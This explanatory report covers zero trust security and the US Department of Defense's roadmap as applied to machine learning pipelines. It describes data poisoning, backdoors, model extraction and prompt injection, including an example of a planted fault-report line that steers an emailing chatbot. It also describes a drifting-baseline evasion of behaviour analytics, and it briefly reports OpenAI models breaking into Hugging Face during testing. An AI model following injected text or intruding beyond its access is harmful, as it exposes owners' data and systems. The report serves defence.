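# Zero trust security and the US Department of Defense's cybersecurity framework for machine learning systems

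## What zero trust is and how a machine learning system works

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which no user, device or program gets access merely because of where it is on a network. Every request for a file, database or service must pass a check on who is asking, from which device and in what circumstances. The US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, must reach a set level of zero trust by the end of fiscal year 2027. Meanwhile, it is putting machine learning models on its networks, along with AI agents, which are models that use tools and take actions over several steps for a user. A machine learning model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and this gives attackers some weaknesses to exploit that older software did not have.

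### From the castle wall to the single request

Organisations long defended their networks at the edge. A firewall, a device that filters traffic, separated the internal network from the internet, and anyone inside could reach much of what the organisation had. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), an account of Google's own network, compares this to a medieval castle, where a visitor who crosses the drawbridge can walk into nearly any room. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) is the standard American reference on zero trust, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207. It uses the example of an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and then mingle with crew and staff at the gates. An area like this, where everyone is trusted because of that one check, is called an implicit trust zone.

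An intruder who gets past the checkpoint with a stolen password or an infected laptop can then move from machine to machine inside the zone with little in the way. Security specialists call this lateral movement, and Rose and colleagues rank it among the biggest challenges for federal agencies. The Department of Defense's *DoD Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) states that adversaries often breach the perimeter and "roam freely within our information systems".

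Doubts about the perimeter are older than the phrase "zero trust". Rose and colleagues trace them to "black core", a plan in which the Department and its Defense Information Systems Agency proposed to secure individual transactions instead of the network's edge, and to the Jericho Forum, which publicised the idea from 2004. Corporate security chiefs had founded the Forum, according to Network Computing's *Jericho Trumpets At Identity's Walls* (2011). Its 2007 "commandments" called for protection close to the asset, devices that could keep to their security policy on a hostile network, and levels of trust that varied with the transaction, the user's role and the risk. The Forum closed in November 2013 because, as Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced, it had made its point and could "declare success". A year later, however, Ward and Beyer wrote that virtually every company still relied on firewalls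 to enforce a perimeter.

John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the name "zero trust". In *No More Chewy Centers* (2010), he cited an old industry saying that a network should be like an M&M, hard outside and soft inside, and argued that the soft centre was the problem. His main example was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to the three big American credit bureaus. Cummings had the clients' passwords, and when a crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report, he programmed a laptop that let his partners download the reports automatically. He left the job in 2000, but the downloads continued for two more years, until a customer, Ford Motor Credit, noticed odd bills. The thieves stole about 30,000 identities.

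Perimeter defenses would not have stopped Cummings, because he was already inside the network and his passwords worked. Kindervag drew three rules from cases like this: secure every connection regardless of location, give each user only the access the job requires (least privilege), and inspect and log all traffic. Following these rules would probably have cut off the passwords when Cummings left and revealed the unusual volume of downloads. A single report that he pulled on an ordinary working day would have been harder to detect.

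Two months later, Kindervag (2010) turned the rules into a network design in *Build Security Into Your Network's DNA*. Designers should start from the data and build outward. They should group similar resources into small zones, each with its own perimeter, and send all traffic between zones through a central gateway that filters and records it. Engineers now call this microsegmentation. Kindervag admitted that some of the equipment did not yet exist.

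Google built a working version of zero trust called BeyondCorp. The company began to rethink its internal network after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009, according to the project's website, *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. In the design that Ward and Beyer describe, an engineer reaches the company's code-review tool by the same route from a Google office or a coffee shop. The laptop presents a certificate that identifies it, and the engineer logs in with a password and a second proof of identity. On every request, a proxy in front of the tool checks that the person belongs to the engineering group, that Google manages the device, and that both have a high enough trust level. If any check fails, the proxy denies the request.

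Google migrated slowly and carefully, first simulating the new rules on employees' machines without blocking any traffic. It looked for users and devices with more than 99.9% of their traffic within the rules for 30 days. Those with more than 99.99% moved on to a trial in which the simulator dropped any traffic outside the rules. A device became a strong candidate for the new network only after another 30 days without trouble.

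NIST's publication of 2020 gave the field its common vocabulary, and the Department has adopted its definition, though it divides the work into seven areas of its own, called pillars. Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". The defender assumes, in other words, that the attacker is already in. Seven tenets follow, here in plain words:

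1. Every source of data and every computing service counts as a resource to protect, including small devices such as sensors.
2. All communication gets the same protection wherever it starts. A request from headquarters has to meet the same requirements as one from a hotel.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs. Permission to open one database opens no other.
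4. Policy sets access according to current evidence: the identity of the requester, the state of the software and the device, and sometimes behaviour, time or place.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of all devices it owns or works with, and can turn away those that have known flaws or show signs of tampering.
6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (deciding what they may do) come before access, and the organisation repeats them as the work goes on.
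7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal and expect most organisations to combine zero trust with older perimeter-based security for an indefinite period. However, GovCIO Media's *NIST's Latest Guidance Bolsters Identity Management* reports that NIST and 24 vendors have built 19 example zero trust systems in the laboratory from commercial products.

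### How a request gets its answer

Suppose an employee with a company laptop wants to open the human resources database, a case that Rose and colleagues use to explain the machinery. Between the laptop and the database stands the policy enforcement point, the component that carries out decisions about access. In this version it has two halves: a small program on the laptop, called an agent (no relation to AI agents), and a gateway directly in front of the database. The database talks only to the gateway. The request then goes through these steps:

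1. The program on the laptop catches the request and forwards it to the policy administrator. With it can go evidence that the enforcement point has gathered: the result of the login check, the application in use, the version of the operating system and its latest security updates.
2. The policy administrator passes the request to the policy engine.
3. The policy engine decides. It has the widest evidence of the three: the identity records and certificates of staff, the known state of each device, activity logs, outside reports of new attacks, and the rules that the owners of the database have set for its use.
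4. The engine records its decision and returns it to the administrator, which needs no other evidence to act. If the answer is yes, the administrator sends both halves of the enforcement point what they need to connect, such as a network address and a session key.
5. The two halves connect, and encrypted data begins to flow.
6. The administrator closes the connection when the work is finished, when time runs out, when the employee fails a renewed identity check, or when a security alert comes in.

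The engine and the administrator make up the policy decision point. They communicate with the enforcement point over a control plane, the channel used to configure and command the system, while the employee's data travels on a separate data plane. The separation matters because an attacker who took control of the engine or the administrator could approve any request.

Rose and colleagues note that an enforcement point cannot apply controls beyond its location in the flow of traffic. Some implicit trust zone therefore always remains behind it, and the designer aims to make that zone as small as possible, ideally a single resource.

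### The trust algorithm

NIST calls the procedure inside the policy engine the trust algorithm. One distinction Rose and colleagues draw is between criteria-based and score-based versions. A criteria-based algorithm lists conditions for each resource and grants access only if all of them hold. A score-based algorithm gives each piece of evidence a value and a weight, adds up the weighted values, and compares the total with a threshold. If the total falls short, the engine can refuse access or grant less of it, such as permission to read a file but not change it.

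Algorithms also differ in whether they consider recent behavior. A singular algorithm evaluates each request on its own, which is fast. A contextual algorithm also considers the recent activity of the person or program making the request. If a personnel employee who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day suddenly requests more than 100, a contextual algorithm can raise an alert, while a singular one may treat each request as permissible. The idea goes back to the start of zero trust. In Dark Reading's *Forrester Pushes 'Zero Trust' Model For Security*, Forrester's analyst gives the hypothetical example of an employee downloading all of a database he does not normally use.

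NIST prescribes no formula, and organisations may set the weights themselves or buy a product that comes with its own. The following one is invented, purely to show the arithmetic. Each score runs from 0 to 1:

score = 0.4 × identity + 0.3 × device + 0.3 × behaviour

The threshold rises with the sensitivity of the resource, graded from 1 to 3:

threshold = 0.45 + 0.15 × sensitivity

A staff calendar (grade 1) then needs a score of 0.60, a training dataset (grade 2) needs 0.75, and the file containing a finished model (grade 3) needs 0.90.

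| Invented requester | Identity | Device | Behaviour | Score | May open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst, laptop missing one security update | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | Calendar, dataset |
| Same analyst after installing the update | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | All three |
| Thief with the analyst's login, on an unknown laptop at night | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.53 | Nothing |
| Thief in control of the analyst's own laptop, keeping to the analyst's habits | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | All three |

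The thief on the unknown laptop is refused despite having a valid login, whereas a perimeter that checked only a password would have let them in. The thief on the analyst's own laptop gets the same access as the analyst, because the evidence is the same. Another weakness is that high scores can offset a low one when scores are added up. A requester with full marks for identity and behaviour but only 0.20 for the device scores 0.76, which is enough to get the dataset even though the laptop is badly neglected. A criteria-based rule that required an up-to-date device would have refused the request.

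Setting the numbers takes trial and error. Rose and colleagues expect a tuning period in which the engine wrongly refuses legitimate requests and administrators adjust the weights. They also suggest that contextual algorithms can catch even an attacker who stays close to normal patterns. That is too hopeful given the arithmetic, because a thief who copies 25 personnel records a day can't be told apart from the employee, at least by that count.

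### The parts of a machine learning pipeline

A machine learning pipeline is the chain of systems that collects data, trains a model on it, stores the model, deploys it and monitors its performance. An organisation might, for example, build one to create a chatbot for the mechanics who repair its trucks.

The organisation would train the chatbot on datasets, in this case repair manuals, fault reports and years of questions with good answers. It would usually start with a general language model that a company had already trained on a huge quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and train it further on these datasets. This saves a great deal of money, but the chatbot inherits whatever was in the original data, which the organisation never saw.

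Training takes place on a cluster, a group of linked computers with chips suited to the arithmetic. The cluster runs the model on a passage of text, has it predict the next word, and measures the error as a number called the loss. It then slightly changes the model's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that reduces the loss. Each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where *L* is the loss, ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. After an enormous number of steps, the resulting weights determine what the model does. A large model has billions of weights, and an engineer cannot tell how it will behave just by reading them.

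The organisation stores the finished weights in a model registry, which keeps each version of a model. Ideally, the registry also keeps each version's provenance, a verifiable record of where it came from and what anyone has done to it since. The organisation then loads a version onto a serving endpoint, the network address that the mechanics' software sends questions to and gets answers from.

Current systems often also include a retrieval store and agent tools. A retrieval store holds documents that the system searches when it receives a question. The system adds the most relevant passages to the model's input along with the question, so the chatbot can use a manual that changed yesterday without new training. Agent tools let the model act, for example by looking up a spare part, placing an order, or running a command on a computer. A chatbot with these tools is an AI agent. Such an agent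 may have its own identity, and the Department calls a program with its own identity a non-person entity.

All of these components are resources as NIST defines the term. An engineer can put an enforcement point in front of each one. The engineer can then let the training cluster read the datasets but not change them, or let the chatbot look up parts but not order them.

### How attackers get at a model

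*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems, separates attacks during training from attacks on a model already in use. In data poisoning, a training attack, the attacker places material in the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. This may make the model worse at everything, or it may create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Researchers found data poisoning in systems that generate signatures for computer worms in 2006 and in spam filters in 2008, before today's chatbots existed.

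An attacker can tamper with a model file without touching the training data, either by changing the model's weights or by hiding malicious code in the file. The victim can then receive the file from a supplier or a public download site.

An attacker who steals a model's weights has the trained model itself. The simple way to steal them is to copy the file. An attacker who cannot reach the file may still query the serving endpoint many times and infer something about the model's weights or design from the answers, a method that Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction.

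A model leaks training data when its answers expose the records it was trained on, sometimes word for word. In a subtler form, membership inference, the attacker learns only whether a particular record was in the training set. If the set consists of patients with one disease, that is enough to reveal a person's diagnosis. Vassilev and colleagues point out that encryption during training does not prevent such leaks, because they occur through the trained model's outputs.

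Evasion means altering an input so that a working model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, small changes to images have led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. For example, someone could add a line to a truck's fault report telling the reader to send the parts inventory to an outside address. A chatbot with an email tool might obey that line, even though a mechanic would dismiss it.

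These attacks require different kinds of access. Copying the weights out of the registry, or replacing a model file there with a doctored one, takes access that no outsider should have. Zero trust is well suited to both problems. Extraction through questions, membership inference and many forms of evasion need only what Vassilev and colleagues call query access, the ability to send the model an input and see the output. Every user of the chatbot has that access. The catalogue rates attacks that assume little or no knowledge of the system as the most practical because they go through the interfaces provided for normal use.

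Poisoning and prompt injection can also occur without breaking any access rule. Suppose a contractor who is authorized to add fault reports adds a false one, and the training cluster, which is authorized to read it, does so. The enforcement point has checked both correctly, but the harm comes from the report's content and takes effect after the check.

Rose and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2020, warning that an attacker with valid credentials can still reach whatever the account is allowed to access, and that somebody might trick an automated program into "performing some task on behalf of the attacker". They were referring to software that helps administer security, and they considered the trick a theoretical possibility. NIST now has a separate project on the security of AI agents. Its request for information on the subject drew more than 500 responses, which will inform a set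 of security controls for agents, according to the NCCoE's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), slides from the agency's cybersecurity centre. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST cites the zero trust publication in a concept paper on the identity of AI agents and asks for ways to limit prompt injection, but the paper does not cover systems that only retrieve documents or that consist of a language model alone.

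The two kinds of defence also differ in how much a defender can rely on them. A cryptographic certificate is either valid or not, and it rests on mathematics that specialists have analysed for decades. The machine learning algorithms in common use have no comparable proofs of security, and Vassilev and colleagues describe many of the defences as measures that people adopt because they appear to work. Zero trust can work well for deciding who may reach a resource. It remains an open question how much of the danger to the Department's machine learning systems comes from people and programs that better checks would have kept out, and how much comes through access that the Department was right to grant.

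## The Pentagon's zero trust strategy, applied to a machine learning pipeline

### The strategy and its deadline

The Department committed to zero trust in a strategy dated October 2022, and a new Zero Trust Portfolio Management Office runs the effort. The military services and defense agencies, which the Department calls components, had to submit plans by September 2023. They must complete a minimum set of work, called the target level, by the end of fiscal year 2027 (30 September 2027). The Department considers this level enough to manage the risks from "currently known threats". The advanced level adds defenses that adapt as threats change.

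The strategy's seven pillars are user, device, application and workload, data, network and environment, automation and orchestration, and visibility and analytics. Each pillar is divided into capabilities, such as multi-factor authentication, and each capability into activities, or individual tasks, such as making an inventory of users. DoD's *Zero Trust Execution Roadmap v1.1* (2024) lists 45 capabilities and 152 activities. The target level includes 91 of the activities, and the advanced level adds the other 61. Three capabilities contain only advanced-level activities, so a DoD component could meet the 2027 deadline for the target level without starting on them.

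Components can choose their own products and designs, as long as they can prove the outcomes to the official who authorises their systems or to the portfolio office. They can retrofit old systems, move to a commercial cloud, or build a cloud on their own premises, and the Department expects most of them to mix the three. The roadmap warns that using a commercial cloud does not automatically deliver zero trust or shift responsibility for security to the provider. A unit that trains a model in a commercial cloud therefore still has to write its own rules about who can access the data and the weights.

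Owners of old systems that cannot comply may apply for a waiver each year. The portfolio office can also change the activities in the target level as attackers adapt, so it could add some for machine learning models without waiting for a new strategy.

The roadmap's durations for individual activities are estimates, but the 2027 deadline is mandatory, according to a later DoD list of the activities. A July 2025 directive requires all unclassified and classified systems to reach at least the target level, according to DoW's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*. The requirement for the advanced level has expanded since 2022, when the Department expected to apply it to only a limited number of systems within the strategy's timeframe. In December 2025, Randy Resnick of the portfolio office told a conference that all components must complete the other 61 activities by fiscal year 2032, according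 to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025).

The 2027 deadline still stood in November 2026, when *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) reported on a speech by Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, the director of the Defense Information Systems Agency. Stanton said that handing a complex zero trust environment to a military command and expecting the command to get the right data to the right place "is a dream" unless the Department also trains the people who will run the environment.

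### From an activity to a security control

An activity title such as "Deny User by Default Policy" is too general to show an administrator which settings to change, or an assessor what to inspect. For that detail, the Department relies on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of specific safeguards that federal agencies already use. These safeguards, called security controls, include reviewing accounts and protecting audit logs, and are grouped into 20 families, from access control to supply chain risk management. A baseline is a standard selection of controls for a generic system, and an overlay adapts that selection to a particular purpose.

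DoD's *Zero Trust Overlays* (2024) map the activities to controls in the catalogue. For each activity, the Department identified the controls, or parts of controls, that together produce the expected outcome, and added guidance on implementing them. Many of the controls were already in the baselines, and much of what the overlays add is therefore context. In a DoD announcement, David McKeown, then the Department's chief information security officer, presented the overlays as a tool for seeing which controls support which activities.

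An invented example shows how a roadmap activity can become a test that a system passes or fails. The truck-repair chatbot from the previous section is held in a model registry, and the activity is to deny users by default. A suitable control would be least privilege. The administrator would remove every standing permission, then grant read or write access by role. An assessor could test this by logging in as a mechanic and trying to download the weights. The finding would go to the official who decides on the authorisation to operate, which is the formal acceptance of a system's risk before anyone uses it.

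The Department insists in the overlays that individual system owners cannot carry the whole responsibility. In a machine learning pipeline, for example, the dataset, training cluster and registry may each have a different owner, and all three may depend on an identity service that a fourth organisation runs. If the dataset's owner keeps poor logs, the registry's owner cannot make up for it.

The National Security Agency (NSA) has since written step-by-step guidance. Its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) covers the first 14 activities of the target level, in which a component finds out what data, applications, devices and users it has. For applications, NSA's *Application and Workload Pillar* suggests recording details such as the vendor, version number, patch level and licence. A useful entry for a model would also name its training data and the general model it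 started from, neither of which is among NSA's examples.

### The seven pillars and a repair chatbot

The roadmap does not map its activities onto a machine learning pipeline. In the table below, the second column lists the Department's stated activities, with some titles shortened. The third and fourth columns are inference, again using the repair chatbot as the example.

| Pillar | Activities in the roadmap | What they would require of the pipeline (inference) | What would remain unchecked (inference) |
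|---|---|---|---|
| User | Deny User by Default Policy; Real-time Approvals | Engineers start with no access to the dataset or weights. Permission to replace a model lasts for one job. | Whether an authorised engineer's new model is any good |
| Device | NPE/PKI, Device under Management; File Integrity Monitoring Tools | Every machine in the training cluster has a certificate. An alarm sounds if the stored weights change. | Whether the weights were sound to begin with |
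| Application and workload | Approved Binaries/Code; Continual Validation | Training code and libraries come from an approved repository, and automated checks run before each release. | Hidden behaviour in the weights |
| Data | Define Data Tagging Standards; File Activity Monitoring | Each fault report carries a label with its handling rules. A log shows which accounts read or changed it. | Whether the report is true |
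| Network and environment | Application and Device Microsegmentation | The serving endpoint can load a model from the registry but cannot reach the training data. | The content of permitted questions and answers |
| Automation and orchestration | Organization Access Profile; Enterprise Security Profile | Written rules give the cluster read access to the dataset and nothing else. | What the cluster learns from the data it reads |
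| Visibility and analytics | Log Analysis; Establish User Baseline Behavior | An alert follows if one mechanic's account sends thousands of questions overnight. | A wrong answer to an ordinary question |

The user pillar offers the most protection against theft. An earlier DoD list of activities requires components to install a tool for managing privileged accounts and use it to control emergency and built-in accounts wherever the software allows. A model registry may well come with a built-in administrator account, and anyone with its password could copy the weights or replace the model. The roadmap's longer-term aim is to remove permanent administrator privileges, so that someone who stole the password would still need approval for the task.

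Some activities fit one part of a pipeline much better than another. A tool that monitors the integrity of files typically computes a short fingerprint of each file, called a hash, and raises an alarm when the hash changes. This works well for finished weights, because altering even one of them changes the hash. It doesn't help during training, because the cluster replaces the weights at every step. The chatbot's store of repair manuals also changes too often for an alarm on every change to be useful, so an engineer would have to record each authorised change and look for changes without a record.

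Microsegmentation has a similar limit. An engineer can easily put a boundary between the serving endpoint and the registry, but machines inside the training cluster exchange results constantly, and checking every exchange would slow training. The engineer would probably have to treat the whole cluster as one zone, which would leave an intruder on one machine free to interfere with the others.

NSA's *Automation and Orchestration Pillar* recommends denying all access by default and attaching conditions to any access that is allowed, including limits on time, place and frequency. A frequency limit would be useful at the serving endpoint, since an attacker needs a great many of a model's answers to copy it. The limit would slow down a single account, but an attacker with 50 accounts could get around it by staying under the limit on each, unless defenders used analytics to detect similar queries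 across the accounts.

The Department places data at the centre of its model, and enforcement points rely on tags that record how sensitive a file is and how people may handle it. In the first activity described in NSA's *Data Pillar*, the Department develops algorithms that help components sort their data for tagging. But it has had no common standard for the tags. "We're all like marching to our own tune," Resnick said, according to MeriTalk, and contrasted this with the intelligence agencies, which do have a common standard. If two services contribute fault reports to the chatbot's dataset and label them differently, an enforcement point cannot apply one rule to both.

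Tags are also lost in training, because nothing marks which weights a restricted report influenced. A careful owner would give the finished model the strictest tag in its training data, but then mechanics without that clearance could not use the chatbot at all, even to ask about tyre pressure. The roadmap's capability definitions contain no rule for this case, though a component could write one.

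### Where the checks stop

The false fault report from the previous section could pass every check in the table. Suppose it tells mechanics that a certain oil-pressure warning is harmless. Its tag is correct, and one report a day is normal for the contractor, so neither the data pillar nor the analytics would stop the chatbot from learning to dismiss the warning.

A defender of the strategy could fairly reply that zero trust was never meant to judge whether information is true. An authorised clerk can also type a false figure into an accounting system, and organisations catch such errors through audits and tests. Zero trust also helps organisations correct these errors, because the logs record who filed the report and when.

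The comparison is weaker for a trained model, though, because deleting the fault report from the dataset leaves its influence on the weights. The owner may have to train the chatbot again, whereas deleting a false figure from a ledger largely ends the problem. The Department's 2022 strategy also promises more than access control. It lists as a benefit that risk-based policies will remedy threats to artificial intelligence, but the roadmap has no activity specifically for protecting a model.

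In the Department's recent plans, the closest thing to a content check is at the borders between networks. According to Harper, Stanton said that a corps commander may choose to accept risky data inside the corps, but that "dirty data" would not enter SIPRNet, the Department's secret network, without passing through a security appliance. Such an appliance can look for malicious code or a forbidden file type, but it cannot determine whether an oil-pressure warning is harmless.

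A better check could fit within the existing framework. The application pillar already includes an activity called "Continual Validation", which means automated checks on software while developers build and release it. A component could add a fixed set of repair questions with known answers and refuse to release any model that gets too many wrong. That would catch the oil-pressure error if the set included that question, but it would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger was not in the test.

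### Machine learning as the gatekeeper

The roadmap's 45 capability definitions mention machine learning and AI only as tools for defenders. In the more modest uses, behaviour analytics profile each user and device and flag departures from the profile, and machine learning helps to tag data and respond to incidents. Other uses go much further. Under the capability named "Artificial Intelligence", components use AI for "risk and access determinations". Under "Automated Dynamic Policies", machine learning and AI automatically update security profiles and device settings, with activities called "AI-enabled Network Access" and "AI-enabled Dynamic Access Control".

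An ordinary policy decision point applies predefined policies, as in the NSA's explanatory scenario, and a person can read those policies to see why a request failed. Once a model assigns the risk scores or adjusts the policies, the reason depends partly on the model's weights, which nobody can read in the same way.

The argument for handing over these decisions is speed. Stanton said the Department must automate configuration changes and conduct its cyber defense "agentically", or it will fall behind adversaries who attack with AI. A human analyst who takes an hour to approve a change can do little against an intruder who moves between machines in seconds. Stanton also warned of the risks, suggesting that the audience imagine an automated change in their own networks and consider its second- and third-order effects. As a remedy, Stanton proposed a simpler, standard architecture, saying the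 Department could not automate safely without one.

A model in this position is open to the attacks described in the previous section. An intruder can fool it by staying close to the stolen account's normal pattern. If the model keeps learning from recent activity, a patient intruder can also poison its training data through ordinary-looking work and so change what it classifies as normal.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose, as an invented example, that an employee opens 25 personnel records a day. The system updates its baseline every evening:

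new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × today's count

It raises an alarm whenever the day's count is more than 1.5 times the baseline. A thief who takes over the account and opens 100 records on the first day sets off the alarm, because the limit is 37.5. But a thief who opens as many records as the limit allows each day raises the baseline, and with it the limit, by 5% a day (0.9 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05). After 21 days the limit is about 104 records, so the thief can open 100 without an alarm. By then the thief has already opened about 1,340 records, while the employee would have opened 525.

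Engineers can make this harder in several ways. A fixed limit of, say, 60 records a day would stop the climb on the eleventh day, whatever the model had learned. Comparing the account's behaviour with its own three months earlier, or with that of colleagues in the same job, would also expose the drift. Each of these measures causes false alarms when someone's work changes, which happens often in a military organisation and is why the baseline is allowed to learn.

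Errors in tagging could do more damage, because many other decisions depend on the tags. If a model labels a sensitive report as routine, every enforcement point will correctly apply the rule for routine reports and let anyone covered by that rule read it. A tagger that is right 99% of the time would mislabel 10,000 documents out of a million. An attacker who learned which wording produces the lower label could use that wording to get sensitive documents mislabeled.

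An attacker could also exploit the opposite mistake by making legitimate users look suspicious so that the system locks them out, perhaps in the middle of an operation. It would be safer to let a model tighten access on its own but require a person to approve any loosening, although that rule alone would not prevent a lockout. Under the roadmap, components first run data loss prevention tools, which stop sensitive files from leaving a network, in a "monitor-only" mode and switch them to blocking later. A component could treat an AI decision-maker the same way, comparing its decisions with the results of applying the written rules for some months before letting it refuse anyone.

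AI agents that defend the network would need a lot of power over it, and zero trust protects less well against their mistakes than against attacks from outside. Asked about the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing, Stanton told Harper that the same defenses keep an AI system out whether or not the attack is deliberate. This is convincing for an outside system, since an enforcement point checks credentials regardless of motive. But an agent with permission to reconfigure the Department's firewalls is already inside, and its requests would pass the identity check even when the change was a bad one. Least privilege could limit the damage, for instance by restricting the agent to one zone at a time.

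The Army is also using AI to help it move to zero trust. Farhat Shah, a cybersecurity specialist at the Army's Communications-Electronics Command, presented a tool in May 2026 that significantly accelerates the transition, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence*. The talk's title connected the tool to the Risk Management Framework, the Department's process for assessing and authorising systems. Planning the transition is a less dangerous job for AI than deciding on live requests, because a person has time to check the result. But if the tool wrongly marked a control as already in place and nobody checked, the gap could pass into the assessment and remain after the deadline.

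### Operational technology and weapons

The 2022 activities were designed for office computers, servers and the like. Much of what the Department owns is operational technology, meaning computers that sense or control something physical, such as a power grid, a water plant or a building's door locks. The Department posted separate guidance for these systems in November 2025. It contains 105 activities, 84 at the target level and 21 at the advanced level, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon posts guidance on implementing zero trust for operational technology*. The deadlines are the ends of fiscal years 2030 and 2033, although Resnick (2025), in *Zero Trust Sprint Update*, labels both dates notional.

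The DoW guidance starts from the fact that operators of such equipment often put safety and continuous operation ahead of secrecy. Old controllers may stop working after a routine security update, and some use industrial protocols with few built-in security features. Cutting off a suspicious device, a standard response on an office network, may shut down the water supply. Resnick called this "a denial of service on yourself". An automated gatekeeper like the one in the roadmap would be especially risky here, since a false alarm could cause the same disruption as an attack. A system's owner may drop an activity that does not apply to the system, but must document the reason.

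Machine learning depends on this equipment because a training cluster needs a great deal of electricity and cooling. The guidance covers both power distribution and building automation. An attacker who switched off the cooling could halt training without accessing any files. Under the current deadlines, a cluster could reach the target level in 2027 while the equipment that cools it has until 2030. The link to machine learning is an inference, because the opening part of the guidance discusses operational technology in general.

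The guidance covers the electrical system that supplies a weapon with power, but leaves the weapon's internal targeting and firing systems to a separate document. A model that recognises targets inside a missile or a drone would fall outside it. In slides from December 2025, Resnick promised guidance for weapon systems "soon", with the deadlines still under discussion. Bernstein (2026), in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology*, reported that defense leaders were working to secure old hardware. Weapons often stay in service for decades, so any zero trust activities for them will have to accommodate computers that cannot run modern identity checks.

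### Strategy 2.0

A second edition of the strategy was supposed to bring all this together. According to MeriTalk, Resnick expected it in September 2025 to arrive by December or January. DefenseScoop reported that by December the estimate had moved to about March 2026. The new edition would extend the target and advanced levels to operational technology, internet-connected devices, critical defense infrastructure and weapon systems.

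There was still no sign of a public release of version 2.0 in early December 2026. In July, the DoW Chief Information Officer's online library listed a "DoW Zero Trust Strategy" but no version 2.0. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the new edition mentions AI. Resnick did not include machine learning systems among the categories he said it would add, so a component that trains a model today has to work out for itself how the 2022 activities apply.

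## Thunderdome, Flank Speed and the Cloud One breach

If zero trust does not work on an ordinary military network, it is unlikely to protect a machine learning model there. The best-known public evidence that zero trust works comes from tests in which two systems, Thunderdome and Flank Speed, passed all or nearly all of the Department's 152 zero trust activities. But auditors have found much of the Department far behind. In November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. One of its sources said the hackers had reached the controls for the whole platform.

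### Thunderdome

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) built Thunderdome as a zero trust package for DoD components that would rather not design their own. It serves the agencies on the shared network DODNet, and others can buy it or choose their own, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025).

DefenseScoop's *DISA’s Thunderdome achieves advanced zero-trust goals* lists three main parts of Thunderdome. An identity system establishes who each user is and what that user may open. A "secure access service edge" is a cloud service that checks traffic close to the user, so a clerk in a field office does not have to connect through a distant headquarters. Software-defined wide area networking lets operators steer traffic between sites from one console instead of adjusting each router by hand. In NIST's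 terms, the identity system supplies evidence to the policy decision point, and the service edge is a natural place for enforcement points.

DISA gave the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton $6.8 million in 2022 to build a prototype, and a production contract worth up to $1.86 billion followed in 2023. The finished design combines dozens of commercial products, according to DISA's *Partnerships power progress* (2025).

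On 2 April 2025, Resnick of the portfolio office announced that Thunderdome had scored "a perfect 152 out of 152", a result validated by a team from the Department's chief information officer. AFCEA's *DISA's Zero-Trust Transformation Takes Major Step Forward* (2025) reported that red teams (testers who play the attacker) and third parties also took part in the testing. Three months earlier, Thunderdome covered only 85 of the 91 target-level activities by the DoD Inspector General's count. DISA may have filled the gaps in those three months, or the two counts may measure different things.

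Most of the product's future users also did not yet have it when it earned the perfect score. DISA planned to install it at six agencies in fiscal year 2025, including the Defense Logistics Agency, and at five more organisations in 2026, including the Missile Defense Agency. Each has its own staff, data and old software, and somebody has to write access rules for all of it. The perfect score therefore makes a good result at the Missile Defense Agency possible, but doesn't guarantee one.

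### Flank Speed

Flank Speed is the Navy's unclassified cloud service, built on Microsoft 365 and Microsoft Azure. The Navy launched it in 2021, when the pandemic had sent much of its staff home, and by 2024 it had more than 560,000 users, according to PEO Digital, the Navy office responsible for it. The Navy built a new system instead of modernising its existing collaboration software, which let its engineers design for zero trust from the start, an advantage that owners of older systems don't have.

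The portfolio office sponsored two rounds of testing. In the summer of 2023, testers measured Flank Speed against the 91 target-level activities. In the spring of 2024, after two months of preparation, a larger group spent a month testing it against all 152 target-level and advanced activities. The group included Navy cyber units, an Army office that imitates enemy threats, the research organisation MITRE, and Microsoft itself. Flank Speed met all 91 target-level activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones. PEO Digital did not name the unmet activity.

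DefenseScoop reported in April 2025 that Flank Speed had since met all 152. That is probably wrong, or at least premature. MeriTalk reported that a senior Navy technology official still gave the figure as 151 that year, and GovCIO Media & Research's *How the Navy Is Scaling Zero Trust with Flank Speed* did too.

Resnick took the Navy's result to show that zero trust works "very effectively" against the latest cyberattacks. Whether the result supports such a strong claim depends on what the testers did.

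### What a purple team can find out

Both systems went through a purple team assessment, in which a red team of attackers and a blue team of defenders work together, whereas in a conventional security test they work separately. The two teams talk constantly during the test, fix the problems they find, and immediately rerun the attack to check the fix, according to a leaflet from the 16th Air Force, whose testers carry out such assessments.

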